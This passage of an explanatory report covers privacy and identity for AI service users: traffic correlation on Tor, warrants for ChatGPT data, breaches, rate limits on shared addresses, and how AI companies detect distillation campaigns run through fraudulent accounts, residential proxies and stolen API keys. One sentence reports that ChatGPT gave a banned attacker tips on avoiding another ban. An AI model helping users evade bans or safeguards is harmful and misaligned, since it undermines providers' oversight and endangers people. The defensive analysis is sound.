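| Uses a wallet that relies on a company's server | Yes | On-path observers; the company | Three or four transactions | Wang and colleagues succeeded over 95% of the time with infrequent users |
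| Calls an AI company's API directly | No | On-path observers; the company | Often many, but with no public record to compare them with | Traffic studies identify topics and models, not accounts |
| Pays for AI from a public blockchain wallet, or uses a peer-to-peer AI network | Payments may be public; records of use depend on the system | Depends on the system | Depends on the user | Neither of the studies in the first two rows tested this |

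The first condition isn't met for direct API customers, because AI companies don't publish which account made a request at what time. An internet provider can see when a customer contacts the AI company, and may be able to infer the topic or the model. But without the published times, it can't draw up a list of candidates, let alone compare several lists.

An outsider who got hold of the company's logs could use them as such a record. But if the logs included IP addresses, they would already link accounts to addresses, and the outsider wouldn't need to analyse any traffic.

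The last row has much less evidence behind it. Biryukov and colleagues thought their method might work on other peer-to-peer networks, but they tested it only on Bitcoin. Wang and colleagues linked wallets to IP addresses without considering what the users were paying for. A wallet used to pay for AI may be as exposed as any other, but their results don't show whether an observer could link the wallet to an AI account or to what its owner asked.

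### Legal demands

A government can get a user's identity by ordering the AI company to hand over its records. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported the first known federal search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data. An undercover agent from Homeland Security Investigations, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, had been chatting with the administrator of a child abuse site on the dark web. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts and answers.

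The prompts had no apparent connection to the crime. One asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*. But they were distinctive enough to point to one account. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, quotes Brewster's description of what the government wanted, which included the user's other conversations, the names and addresses associated with the account, and any payment data. OpenAI apparently complied by sending a spreadsheet, whose contents aren't public. It isn't clear whether the "addresses" included IP addresses.

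The agents knew a pseudonym from the site and some text its owner had typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI's records could connect that text to an account, so nobody had to match traffic.

It is hard to tell how much the warrant helped. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, credits it with helping to solve the case. But Gizmodo reports that agents identified the suspect from his own remarks to the undercover agent, such as where he had lived and his work for a military base. It also reports that the department didn't ask OpenAI for identifying information because it believed it already knew who he was. The last claim conflicts with the list in Brewster's report, which is probably more reliable because Forbes had reviewed the warrant. The warrant seems to be under seal again.

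Investigators ordinarily start with a suspect and get a warrant for that person's data. Pfefferkorn coined the term "reverse prompt warrant" for a warrant they use to find out who typed a known prompt. She considered this warrant properly limited because it covered a single user whom the agents already had good reason to suspect. She worries that investigators will seek to identify everyone who entered a certain prompt, including people with innocent reasons for it.

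OpenAI (2026) requires government requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", and a broad request of this kind would seem to fail that test. But if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably find many. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) compares this to Google's situation. Google used to answer warrants for the identities of everyone whose phone had been in a certain area, and these warrants grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply.

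An AI company could limit its exposure in a similar way. As Abdalla explains, a government can obtain only data the company has kept, and can link it to a user only if the company has stored it in a form that allows this. But keeping less data makes safety work more difficult.

For users in the United States, OpenAI's policy requires a warrant before it gives investigators the content of conversations. It will disclose other information, such as a name, email address or payment details, in response to a subpoena, which investigators can often issue without a judge's approval. OpenAI says it notifies the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency. The company also responds to valid demands in civil lawsuits (OpenAI, 2026), so a private opponent may be able to obtain a user's data.

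Government requests are few but rising quickly. OpenAI received 71 in the second half of 2024, according to Pfefferkorn. A year later, it counted 309 over six months and disclosed non-content data about 307 accounts and content from 84. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 requests for the first half of 2026, including 620 for non-content data. Anthropic received 22 requests for user data in the second half of 2025 and provided data in response to nine.

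These counts leave out US national security requests, which the companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 was 0 to 249.

### Breaches of account data

Criminals can bypass the legal process by breaking into a company that holds account data, which may be a contractor the customer has never heard of. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) describes a data theft from Mixpanel, which analysed how people used the website where OpenAI's API customers manage their accounts. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day.

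The stolen data may have included:

- the name and email address on the account
- the user's approximate location, down to the city
- the user's browser and operating system, and the websites that had referred them
- the account's user or organisation ID.

OpenAI's list doesn't include IP addresses. But if a customer had given their real name, a thief could use the data to link the account ID directly to that name. A real name usually identifies someone better than an IP address does. OpenAI did not say how many people were affected.

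According to OpenAI, the thief did not get any prompts, answers, API usage data, API keys, payment details or government IDs. So the thief could have learned that someone had an OpenAI account, but not what they used it for. OpenAI warned that criminals might use the data to write convincing phishing emails. It stopped using Mixpanel and began a wider review of its contractors' security. In December it clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API website.

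Sending API requests through Tor would not have prevented this exposure. Mixpanel collected its data when customers visited the website, and the name on an account stays the same however the customer connects.

### What Tor changes for an API user

If a customer sends every API request through Tor, their internet provider sees a connection to Tor instead of one to the AI company. Anyone who obtains the AI company's records may still find a name or payment details attached to the account, but the IP addresses will lead only to Tor.

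An observer would have to match the traffic entering Tor with the traffic leaving it to recover the customer's own IP address. A flow is the traffic of one connection, recorded at one end. DeepCoFFEA, an earlier matching system, compares every flow at the entry with every flow at the exit, which comes to 40 billion pairs if there are 200,000 flows at each end.

Two recent systems avoid most of these comparisons. They convert each flow into a set of numbers so that the two ends of a connection get similar numbers, then search for matches only among flows whose numbers are close. One of these systems, *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026), was nearly 15 times faster than DeepCoFFEA on about 200,000 flows and slightly more accurate.

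The other system can work with incomplete recordings. Earlier researchers usually assumed that the observer had recorded each connection from the start and that every flow had a matching flow at the other end. Wu, Divakaran and colleagues (2025), in *RECTor*, dropped both assumptions and added similar traffic from unrelated users, such as people visiting the same website. Under the noisiest conditions, their system found up to 60% more true matches than earlier systems.

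Hong and colleagues then simulated how much traffic a realistic observer would see. In one simulation, an observer who ran a set of Tor relays recorded 13,889 flows at the entry and 36,300 at the exit. These make about 504 million possible pairs, of which only 352 were real matches. A system that wrongly matched one pair in a million would produce about 500 false matches, more than all the real ones.

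Accuracy fell sharply under these conditions. On a score that combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, InstantCoFFEA dropped from 0.96 in the easier test with 200,000 flows to 0.53 when real matches were this rare. DeepCoFFEA fell from 0.94 to 0.42. A score of 0.53 is still far better than guessing, so an observer could expect to find some real matches. But the high accuracy in earlier studies overstates the danger to a typical Tor user.

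Neither group tested traffic to AI services. Even a correct match would show only that someone at an IP address had contacted the AI company, because TLS still hides the API key after the traffic leaves Tor. To link the IP address to an account, the observer would also need the company's records of which account made each request. A government might obtain those records with a legal demand and get the traffic at the customer's end from an internet provider. A stranger would have much more trouble getting either.

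## Could limits against abuse be used to cut people off from an AI service?

Bitcoin's old ban rule let one person shut out every Tor user, because servers identified them only by their shared IP addresses. An AI company identifies its customers by their accounts, so it doesn't have to block one customer for what another does from the same address. But a similar problem can arise when many people reach a model through one app, because they share the app's account and abuse by one can make the others lose access.

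### Limits on accounts

AI companies limit how many requests a customer can send each minute, both to share out capacity and to prevent misuse. These limits apply to accounts or parts of accounts. OpenAI sets them for each organisation and each project, but not for individual users. Google applies its Gemini limits to a project, however many API keys the project has. According to its *Usage limits*, Mistral AI applies them to a workspace, which is a section of a customer's account. For apps built with Google's Firebase tools, a project's limit covers every IP address that uses it, according to Google's *Rate limits and quotas*.

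Two customers behind the same carrier-grade NAT therefore have separate allowances, and neither can use up the other's. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, new organisations may also start with a smaller allowance, which grows as they build a history, as a precaution against fraud and abuse. This should also make a ban more effective, because a banned customer who returns under a new account may have to start again with the smaller allowance.

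People who work through the same account share its allowance. Anthropic suggests that an organisation limited to 40,000 input tokens a minute could cap one workspace at 30,000, leaving at least 10,000 for the rest of the organisation.

### Where the IP address still matters

AI companies refuse some requests because of the IP address. OpenAI returns one error when an API request comes from an address outside the customer's approved list, and another when it comes from an unsupported country. The customer controls the first restriction, and its main danger is a mistake in the list. OpenAI advises customers to check every address their programs use before turning on the restriction.

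The second restriction depends on estimating where an address is, and the estimate can be wrong. In *OpenAI API 403 Error from GCP asia-northeast3 Region*, a post on a Google Cloud forum, a developer reports that OpenAI began refusing requests from a previously working program in Google's Seoul data centre. The error message gave an unsupported country as the reason. OpenAI acknowledges that people can also get this error after they return home from an unsupported country.

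Customers can also lose their accounts because of their location. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that anyone who uses its services from an unsupported country may have their account blocked or suspended. This penalty would still apply when the customer connected from a different IP address. If a company relied on the IP address alone to estimate location, a wrong estimate could do lasting harm to someone who had broken no rule.

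OpenAI also uses Cloudflare, which blocks addresses when it detects suspicious activity. OpenAI says this may happen because the user has a VPN that hides their original address, or because the address is in a "high-risk area". Its advice is about VPNs, but Tor also hides the original address, so Tor users may well be blocked too.

### How websites treat Tor and shared addresses

Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, visited the 500 most popular websites through Tor exit relays. In 20% of attempts to load a front page, the site blocked them or treated them worse than other visitors, for example by requiring a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. This happened more often when they tried to search or log in. An earlier study had found that only 3.6% of the top 1,000 sites blocked Tor, but Singh and colleagues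 showed that the earlier study's simpler crawler missed some of the blocking.

Many websites rely on commercial blacklists of suspicious IP addresses. Singh and colleagues found that 88% of Tor relays were on at least one such list. About 7% of the blacklists added relays soon after they joined Tor, apparently as a matter of policy. The rest seem to have reacted to abuse, as Bitcoin servers did. Relay operators could do little to avoid being listed. Restricting a relay to fewer kinds of traffic didn't keep it off the lists, probably because it still carried web traffic, the main channel for abuse.

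Websites had reasons to be wary of Tor. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate by Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, that a request from Tor was 30 times more likely to be an attack than one from elsewhere. But Akamai found that Tor users were just as likely as other people to buy something. The researchers ran ten exit relays, which had about 3,050 users at a time and drew five or six complaints a day. One complaint can concern a lot of traffic, so these figures don't measure the amount of abuse, but they suggest that most people using a typical relay had nothing to do with it.

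The study is nearly a decade old, but Tor users still meet blocks and CAPTCHAs on ordinary websites. If an AI service accepts Tor but bans individual exit relays for abuse, one person could get a relay banned for everyone else who uses it. This attack wouldn't work against a service that already refuses all Tor connections.

Carrier-grade NAT puts more people at risk, because services normally accept its shared addresses. Giotsas and Fayed note that Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, warned in 2015 that blacklisting one such address as a source of spam could affect a provider's "entire subscriber base". They found that Cloudflare's system for detecting automated traffic, which looks at many features of each request, did not treat shared addresses unfairly. The extra limits that Cloudflare's customers put on these addresses probably come from cruder rules, such as a cap on requests per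 address, which a thousand people sharing an address will reach sooner than one person would.

If an AI company set limits by IP address without allowing for shared addresses, it would probably block innocent people most often in Africa, where the most users share each address.

### What a blocked address costs a customer

A verified customer whose exit relay is blocked still has their account, API keys and verified status, and can try another relay or connect directly.

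If the company blocks every exit relay, the customer has to reveal their own address or stop using the service, much as Bitcoin users did in 2014. But a direct connection to an AI service exposes the customer to the company and the internet provider rather than to strangers. That could still be dangerous if the customer's government punishes people for using the service.

Losing an account is worse because it cuts the customer off whatever IP address they use. The account may also be hard to replace, since OpenAI lets each person verify only one. But a stranger can't cause this just by using the same IP address as the customer. They would need a way to act through the account, such as its login or an API key. This is one reason OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells customers to revoke an exposed key promptly.

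### When one user endangers a whole app

An app built on another company's model usually sends all its users' requests through one API account. Those users can look like a single customer to the AI company, much as everyone behind an exit relay looked like a single computer to a Bitcoin server.

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it added checks for dangerous requests, which currently cover biology and chemistry. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a separate system that can suspend an organisation temporarily. OpenAI is still adjusting this system and expects it to flag some legitimate security work.

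The remedy is a stable label for each user, which OpenAI recommends to app makers and calls a safety identifier. The app can create the label by hashing the user's email address, which means running it through a function that always gives the same output for the same input and is hard to reverse. OpenAI blocks a label when it is confident that the person has broken its rules. In cybersecurity cases, it does so only after warnings and a staff review.

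Other AI companies can also use such labels. Vercel runs a gateway through which apps can reach models from several companies, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* lists Anthropic and Meta among those that can receive a label for each user. OpenRouter, which runs a similar gateway, warns that if an app doesn't label its users, they all appear to the AI company under one identity, so a block caused by one user can affect the app's whole account.

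How well labels work depends on how well the app can recognise its own users. Someone who opens a second account with the app may get a second label, so OpenAI asks app makers to stop blocked users from returning. It recommends that users register and log in, and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. An app that doesn't make people log in can label only the session. Such an app collects less information about its users, which protects their privacy but makes it harder to avoid penalising them for what other users do.

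Even an app that labels each user can lose its account if its users keep breaking the rules. But OpenAI's process is much slower than Bitcoin's, in which a single faulty message could lead to a 24-hour ban. OpenAI's warnings give the app's maker time to find the person responsible. Nobody seems to have published a case of someone deliberately getting an app cut off.

### One abuser among a thousand

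Suppose 1,000 people share an IP address through their internet provider, and all of them use the same chatbot. The chatbot has 50,000 users, and its maker reaches the AI model through one API account. One of the 1,000 misuses the model.

| Penalty | Who imposes it | People cut off | Innocent people cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the shared IP address | The chatbot's maker | 1,000, unless they connect from another address | 999 |
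| Ban on the chatbot's API account | The AI company | 50,000 | 49,999 |
| Ban on the abuser's label | The AI company | 1 | 0 |

The AI company can't ban the shared address, because it receives the requests from the chatbot's server. If the 1,000 people each had their own API account, an account ban would affect only the abuser. Whether an account ban is more precise than an address ban therefore depends on how many people use the account.

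Mistakes matter too. Suppose that the AI company wrongly flags one user in 10,000 each month. The chatbot would then have five wrongly flagged users in an average month, and the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

If a single flag suspended the API account, the chatbot would go offline nearly every month even if nobody misused it. This is a good reason to act against an organisation only after repeated warnings. With labels, the same false flags would cut off about five people a month, who would need a way to appeal.

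### Appeals

An organisation that loses access because of OpenAI's cybersecurity checks can ask support to restore it before the seven-day restriction ends. The user of an app has to go through the app's maker instead, because OpenAI can notify the maker that it has blocked a label, but only the maker knows whose label it is. Under the biology and chemistry checks, even the maker may not be able to help, because OpenAI currently has no way to unblock a label.

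OpenAI suggests that people blocked because of their IP address turn off any VPN, connect from a different place or wait. Turning off a VPN is easy, but someone blocked because their internet provider makes them share an address can't turn off the sharing. Someone who wrongly gets the unsupported-country error can try another browser or clear their cookies. If they still can't get into their account, OpenAI's support staff can help them cancel a subscription.

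People who can't log in can get help from Anthropic with deleting their account, exporting their data and managing a subscription. Anthropic also lets people appeal if they fail an identity check.

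## What do IP addresses add to misuse monitoring, and where does the monitoring fail?

AI companies also use IP addresses to work out which accounts belong together. Someone who breaks the rules on a large scale may hold thousands of accounts under different names, so banning one achieves little. If several accounts have used the same address, the company has reason to investigate them together. In 2026 Anthropic described tracing large groups of accounts to Chinese AI companies, partly by comparing IP addresses.

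### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Distillation means training an AI model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese rivals of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

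Anthropic's location rules bar Chinese companies, so the three went through proxy services, which resell access to AI models and spread customers' requests over many accounts. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests, which made the distillation harder to detect.

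A single distillation request can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and base its conclusions on real data. The misuse became apparent only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. A company that examined each account separately could easily have missed it.

Anthropic says it attributed each campaign to a particular company "with high confidence". It cites matching IP addresses, request metadata (information that accompanies a request, apart from its text), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour on their own services.

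The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns, and metadata led Anthropic to specific researchers at the company. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as a group, but their metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic traced MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, then compared the timing with the company's published product plans. Anthropic caught this campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

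Anthropic mentions IP addresses only in its general description of the evidence, so we can't tell how much they contributed to any one case. It credits metadata, not IP addresses, with leading it to individual people.

All this comes from Anthropic, which published its conclusions without the records behind them. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) reported the next day that none of the three companies had issued an official statement. China's Ministry of Commerce responded that summer to similar accusations about Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in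 both countries.

Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, connected the accusations to a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. People who disagree about whether a company may learn from a rival's answers can still agree that it shouldn't open thousands of accounts under false names. The question of false accounts matters more for identity checks.

Other AI companies and US agencies have made similar accusations. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American models in a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February, according to TechInformed. The Hacker News reported that Google had disrupted attempts to use more than 100,000 prompts to extract the reasoning abilities of its Gemini models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six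 Chinese companies of model distillation in September. These accusations make Anthropic's account more credible, but they aren't fully independent of it, because Anthropic shares its evidence with other AI companies and the authorities.

### Grouping accounts and naming people

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) gives more examples, including an account that had drafted a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Its logins came through proxies that a banned network of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The IP addresses tied the account to the banned network, but they could not show which customer had written the application. Anthropic reported that this customer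 was a laboratory with ties to a state, and seems to have learned this from the application itself.

In another case, the most useful link was outside Anthropic's service. Someone had used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake news websites aimed at readers on six continents. The sites looked independent but shared hosting infrastructure, which let investigators connect them to a single Claude account. The investigators traced the operation to a French advertising agency.

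Investigators may also need help from people. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence abroad, led Anthropic to an account that produced propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. The project's reporting confirmed the identities of the people involved.

These cases suggest that a shared IP address is a good reason to look at two accounts together but poor evidence of who is behind them. How good a reason depends on how many other people use the address. Suppose 55 accounts have used an address behind carrier-grade NAT, and five of them belong to an operator whom the company has just banned. If the company banned every account that had used the address, only

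5 / 55 ≈ 9%

of its bans would be right. Now suppose it also requires a second sign, such as closely coordinated timing, which all five of the operator's accounts show but only one unrelated account in 100 does. It would then expect to ban five guilty accounts and half an innocent one, so about 91% of its bans would be right.

This calculation assumes that the second sign is independent of the address. If the 50 innocent users all work for one company and start at nine o'clock, their timing may match too. But the calculation still shows why Anthropic's investigators would want to combine addresses with payments, timing and metadata.

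IP addresses also have the advantage of meaning the same thing to every company. OpenAI can search its own logs for an IP address that Anthropic shares, but it may have nothing to compare with the name of a banned Claude account. Anthropic published some of the addresses that attackers had used, including that of a US proxy that carried the traffic of a network of deceptive dating apps.

### Home connections for hire

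A residential proxy sends its customers' traffic through other people's home internet connections, so an AI company sees requests that appear to come from an ordinary household, perhaps in a different country from the customer. Some householders knowingly install the proxy software because the provider pays them for spare capacity. Others install it without knowing it, by buying a device that already contains it or downloading an app that hides it.

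In January 2026 Google took legal action to seize the domains that controlled the devices in IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). Google had seen more than 550 threat groups use IPIDEA's addresses in a single week, including groups from China, North Korea, Iran and Russia. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* adds that Google found IPIDEA's software in over 600 seemingly harmless Android apps. Google believed its action had removed millions of devices from the network. Residential proxies also have legal uses, such as comparing prices or testing apps, so using one doesn't prove that a customer is doing anything wrong.

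Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) acknowledges that operators adapted by buying capacity from their competitors. In July, Google worked with the FBI and others against a second network, NetNut, which it estimated had at least two million devices. It had seen 316 groups use suspected NetNut addresses in one week in June. Google concluded that lasting disruption would require action against several connected networks, because they resell one another's capacity.

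These proxies make IP addresses misleading about users' locations. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Proxies also make addresses less reliable for grouping accounts, because unrelated customers of a proxy service may share an address. Anthropic found that some fraudulent accounts carrying Alibaba's requests had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A correct match between two such accounts may show only that their users bought access from the same reseller.

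Google warns that service providers may also flag or block the householders' legitimate traffic because of what strangers have done through their connections.

### Failures at each step

Anthropic's reports contain failures at all five steps of identity-based monitoring, from verifying customers to enforcing bans.

Verification failed when proxy services opened thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards. Anthropic said in February that fraudsters most often used its sign-up routes for students and teachers, security researchers, and startups, and that it had tightened verification for all three. But it didn't say how many of the fraudulent accounts had passed a check of a passport or other document. Most had probably never faced one, since Anthropic asked for documents in only a few situations. So these accounts are better evidence of what happens without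 strict verification than of strict verification failing.

But some cases suggest how a stricter check could fail. MiniMax set up a shell company with no obvious link to itself that resold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A business check might confirm that such a company exists without revealing who controls it. A Russian-speaking criminal got past identity checks at online exchanges and marketplaces, and also exploited checks that victims had completed with their genuine documents. An AI company could face the same problem if a stranger's real passport passed its check.

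The second step, binding the account, fails when someone other than the customer uses the account. In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and other organisations, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic says the campaign ran for a month entirely on API keys stolen from its customers. In another case, criminals used one stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check would not have exposed these attackers, because the accounts belonged to the customers whose keys were stolen. An approved list of IP addresses, which OpenAI uses for its most restricted security model, offers some protection against the use of stolen keys.

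Resale breaks the same link, and it can harm the buyer. One group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly gave its customers a different model. It also stole their Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers, so the customers lost control of accounts that might still be in their own names.

Even accurate logs can fail to identify who wrote a request. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, while the customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. Anthropic's records would have linked these requests to fraudulent accounts and proxy addresses rather than to the people who wrote them. Some requests contained sensitive material, such as surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.

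Some business customers also have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't store the content of their requests. This protects confidential work, but one platform for life scientists in regions that Anthropic doesn't serve used such an agreement to hide what its users were asking.

Misuse is hard to detect when each conversation looks normal. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps, which it advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 users exchanged about 2.4 million messages with these personas in two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

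The problem is harder in biology, where researchers used Claude to redesign toxins in ways that could lead to either painkillers or weapons. Anthropic's automatic filter let most of this work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concluded that a filter can't reliably distinguish good intentions from bad in such technical work, and that the company will need evidence about the account and the institution behind it. OpenAI had given much the same reason for verifying security researchers.

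A ban may keep an operator out for only a few days. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind the life-science platform after Anthropic's filter blocked a request concerning a virus that researchers wanted to make more transmissible. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba had a second group to turn to.

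The life-science platform also used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Each provider can monitor only its own service, so someone it refuses or bans may go elsewhere. None of the five steps applies to someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, because that requires no account with a provider. Anthropic fears that distillation will make this worse, since a company that copies Claude's abilities and publishes the resulting model is unlikely to have copied Claude's safeguards as well.

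### The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Staff reviewed it and banned the user, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that the company had a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second ChatGPT account only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI then gave the account to the police and promised to improve the system. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) later cited a Mother Jones investigation, which reported that ChatGPT itself gave the attacker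 tips on avoiding another ban.

O'Leary didn't explain why the system missed the second account. The order of events suggests that the account was found through a name after automatic detection had missed it, which is an argument for verifying names. If OpenAI had required an identity document for each account, and the attacker had used their own both times, it could have refused the second account. But it would have had to ask everyone who opened an account for a document, because it could not have known in advance which new user to check.

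The more important decision was whether to call the police, and an identity check would not have settled it. OpenAI judged in 2025 that the conversations didn't show credible and imminent planning. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under its revised rules, by which a user no longer needs to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police, according to DW.

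By October, victims, families and school staff had filed 37 lawsuits against OpenAI, and the government of British Columbia had filed its own. The lawyer 정 (2026) notes in a column for the South Korean news site iNews24 that nobody has yet proved in court how specific the conversations were or whether a report would have prevented the killings. 정 also points out that companies have an incentive not to screen conversations for danger, because a company that does can be said to have taken control of the risk and may carry more legal responsibility than one that never looks.

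### Do identity checks deter misuse?

Supporters of identity checks argue that the checks make abuse more expensive, especially for people who need many accounts. The added cost can be roughly estimated from the February figures, in which the three campaigns averaged about 690 exchanges per account. If every account had required a separate false identity, at a hypothetical price of $20, the 24,000 identities would have cost $480,000, or about 3 cents per exchange. If Anthropic had banned accounts after half as many exchanges, the cost would have doubled to about 6 cents per exchange.

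That price might be too high for a spammer. It might be cheap for a large AI company, since Anthropic says distillation costs a fraction of what independent development does. Someone who wants one account to plan one crime would pay only $20. On this reasoning, checks deter bulk abuse best when the abuser earns little from each request, and they deter a well-funded company or a determined individual much less.

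Identity checks can also make a ban last longer, which is one benefit of OpenAI's limit of one verified account per person. Anthropic uses checks more selectively, asking for ID when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and banning accounts that don't provide it. This spares most customers the check, but it works only if Anthropic has already detected such signs.

Some evidence suggests that restricted access keeps people out. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which it offers only to selected partners. The Russian-speaking criminal who had bypassed identity checks elsewhere tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, but never got access to the model. But these models also had few users and were protected in other ways, so we can't credit identity checks alone. Anthropic may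 also have missed some intrusions.

Critics can point to what happened after Anthropic tightened its verification in February:

| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
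| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

A seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. At its peak, it produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter dated 10 June, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

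These figures show that large-scale distillation continued despite the tighter rules, but the rules may still have reduced it. Anthropic may have become better at finding such campaigns, and it tightened only some of the routes to an account.

Critics also complain that honest people bear much of the burden. They have to hand over documents, and some fail the checks for reasons unrelated to misuse, as the Taiwanese developer and perhaps some of the Russian users did. The hacktivist who used stolen keys did not have to verify their identity at all. Checks based on affiliation would also affect many people doing harmless work. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

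Both sides have to account for safeguards that don't depend on identity, which in two cases limited what people could get from models after location rules had failed to keep them out. Zhipu stopped trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model because its safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to older or rival models that it considered less protected. A researcher who worked on dangerous forms of bird flu, and hid their location behind a US server, used only Anthropic's weakest class of models because filters on the stronger ones would have blocked the work.

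But such safeguards also block legitimate scientists, who may need the same answers that would help an attacker. Anthropic therefore argues that the most capable biology models should be available only through programmes for trusted users, combined with filters on the most dangerous content. The case for verification is strongest there, because there are few people to check and wrongly approving or rejecting someone could do serious harm.

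## Can users be verified without exposing what they ask and from where?

When a customer passes an AI company's identity check, the company can put their name, IP address and everything they ask into one record. Often the company only needs to know that the customer is entitled to use the model and hasn't used it too much. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on ways to prove this without giving a name, and Apple and Google now use some of them for AI features on their phones. But companies also rely on such records to recognise when one operator has thousands of accounts, so anonymity makes some misuse harder to find.

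### Hiding the address with a relay

An ordinary proxy hides a user's IP address from a service, but the service can still link requests from the same person if they arrive over one connection. Opening a new connection for every request would prevent this but make requests slower. Oblivious HTTP, an internet standard from January 2024, solves the problem by encrypting each request separately.

In *Oblivious HTTP* (Thomson and Wood, 2024), the user's software encrypts a request so that only a gateway at the service can read it, then sends it to a relay run by another organisation. The relay's operator learns the user's IP address but can't read the request. The gateway decrypts the request without learning where it came from, and the answer returns the same way. The scheme requires only limited trust in the relay, but the relay's operator mustn't pool records with the service, because together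 they could match addresses to requests by timing.

A relay doesn't help if the request carries an API key, so an anonymous customer needs another way to prove they are entitled to an answer.

### Signing a number without reading it

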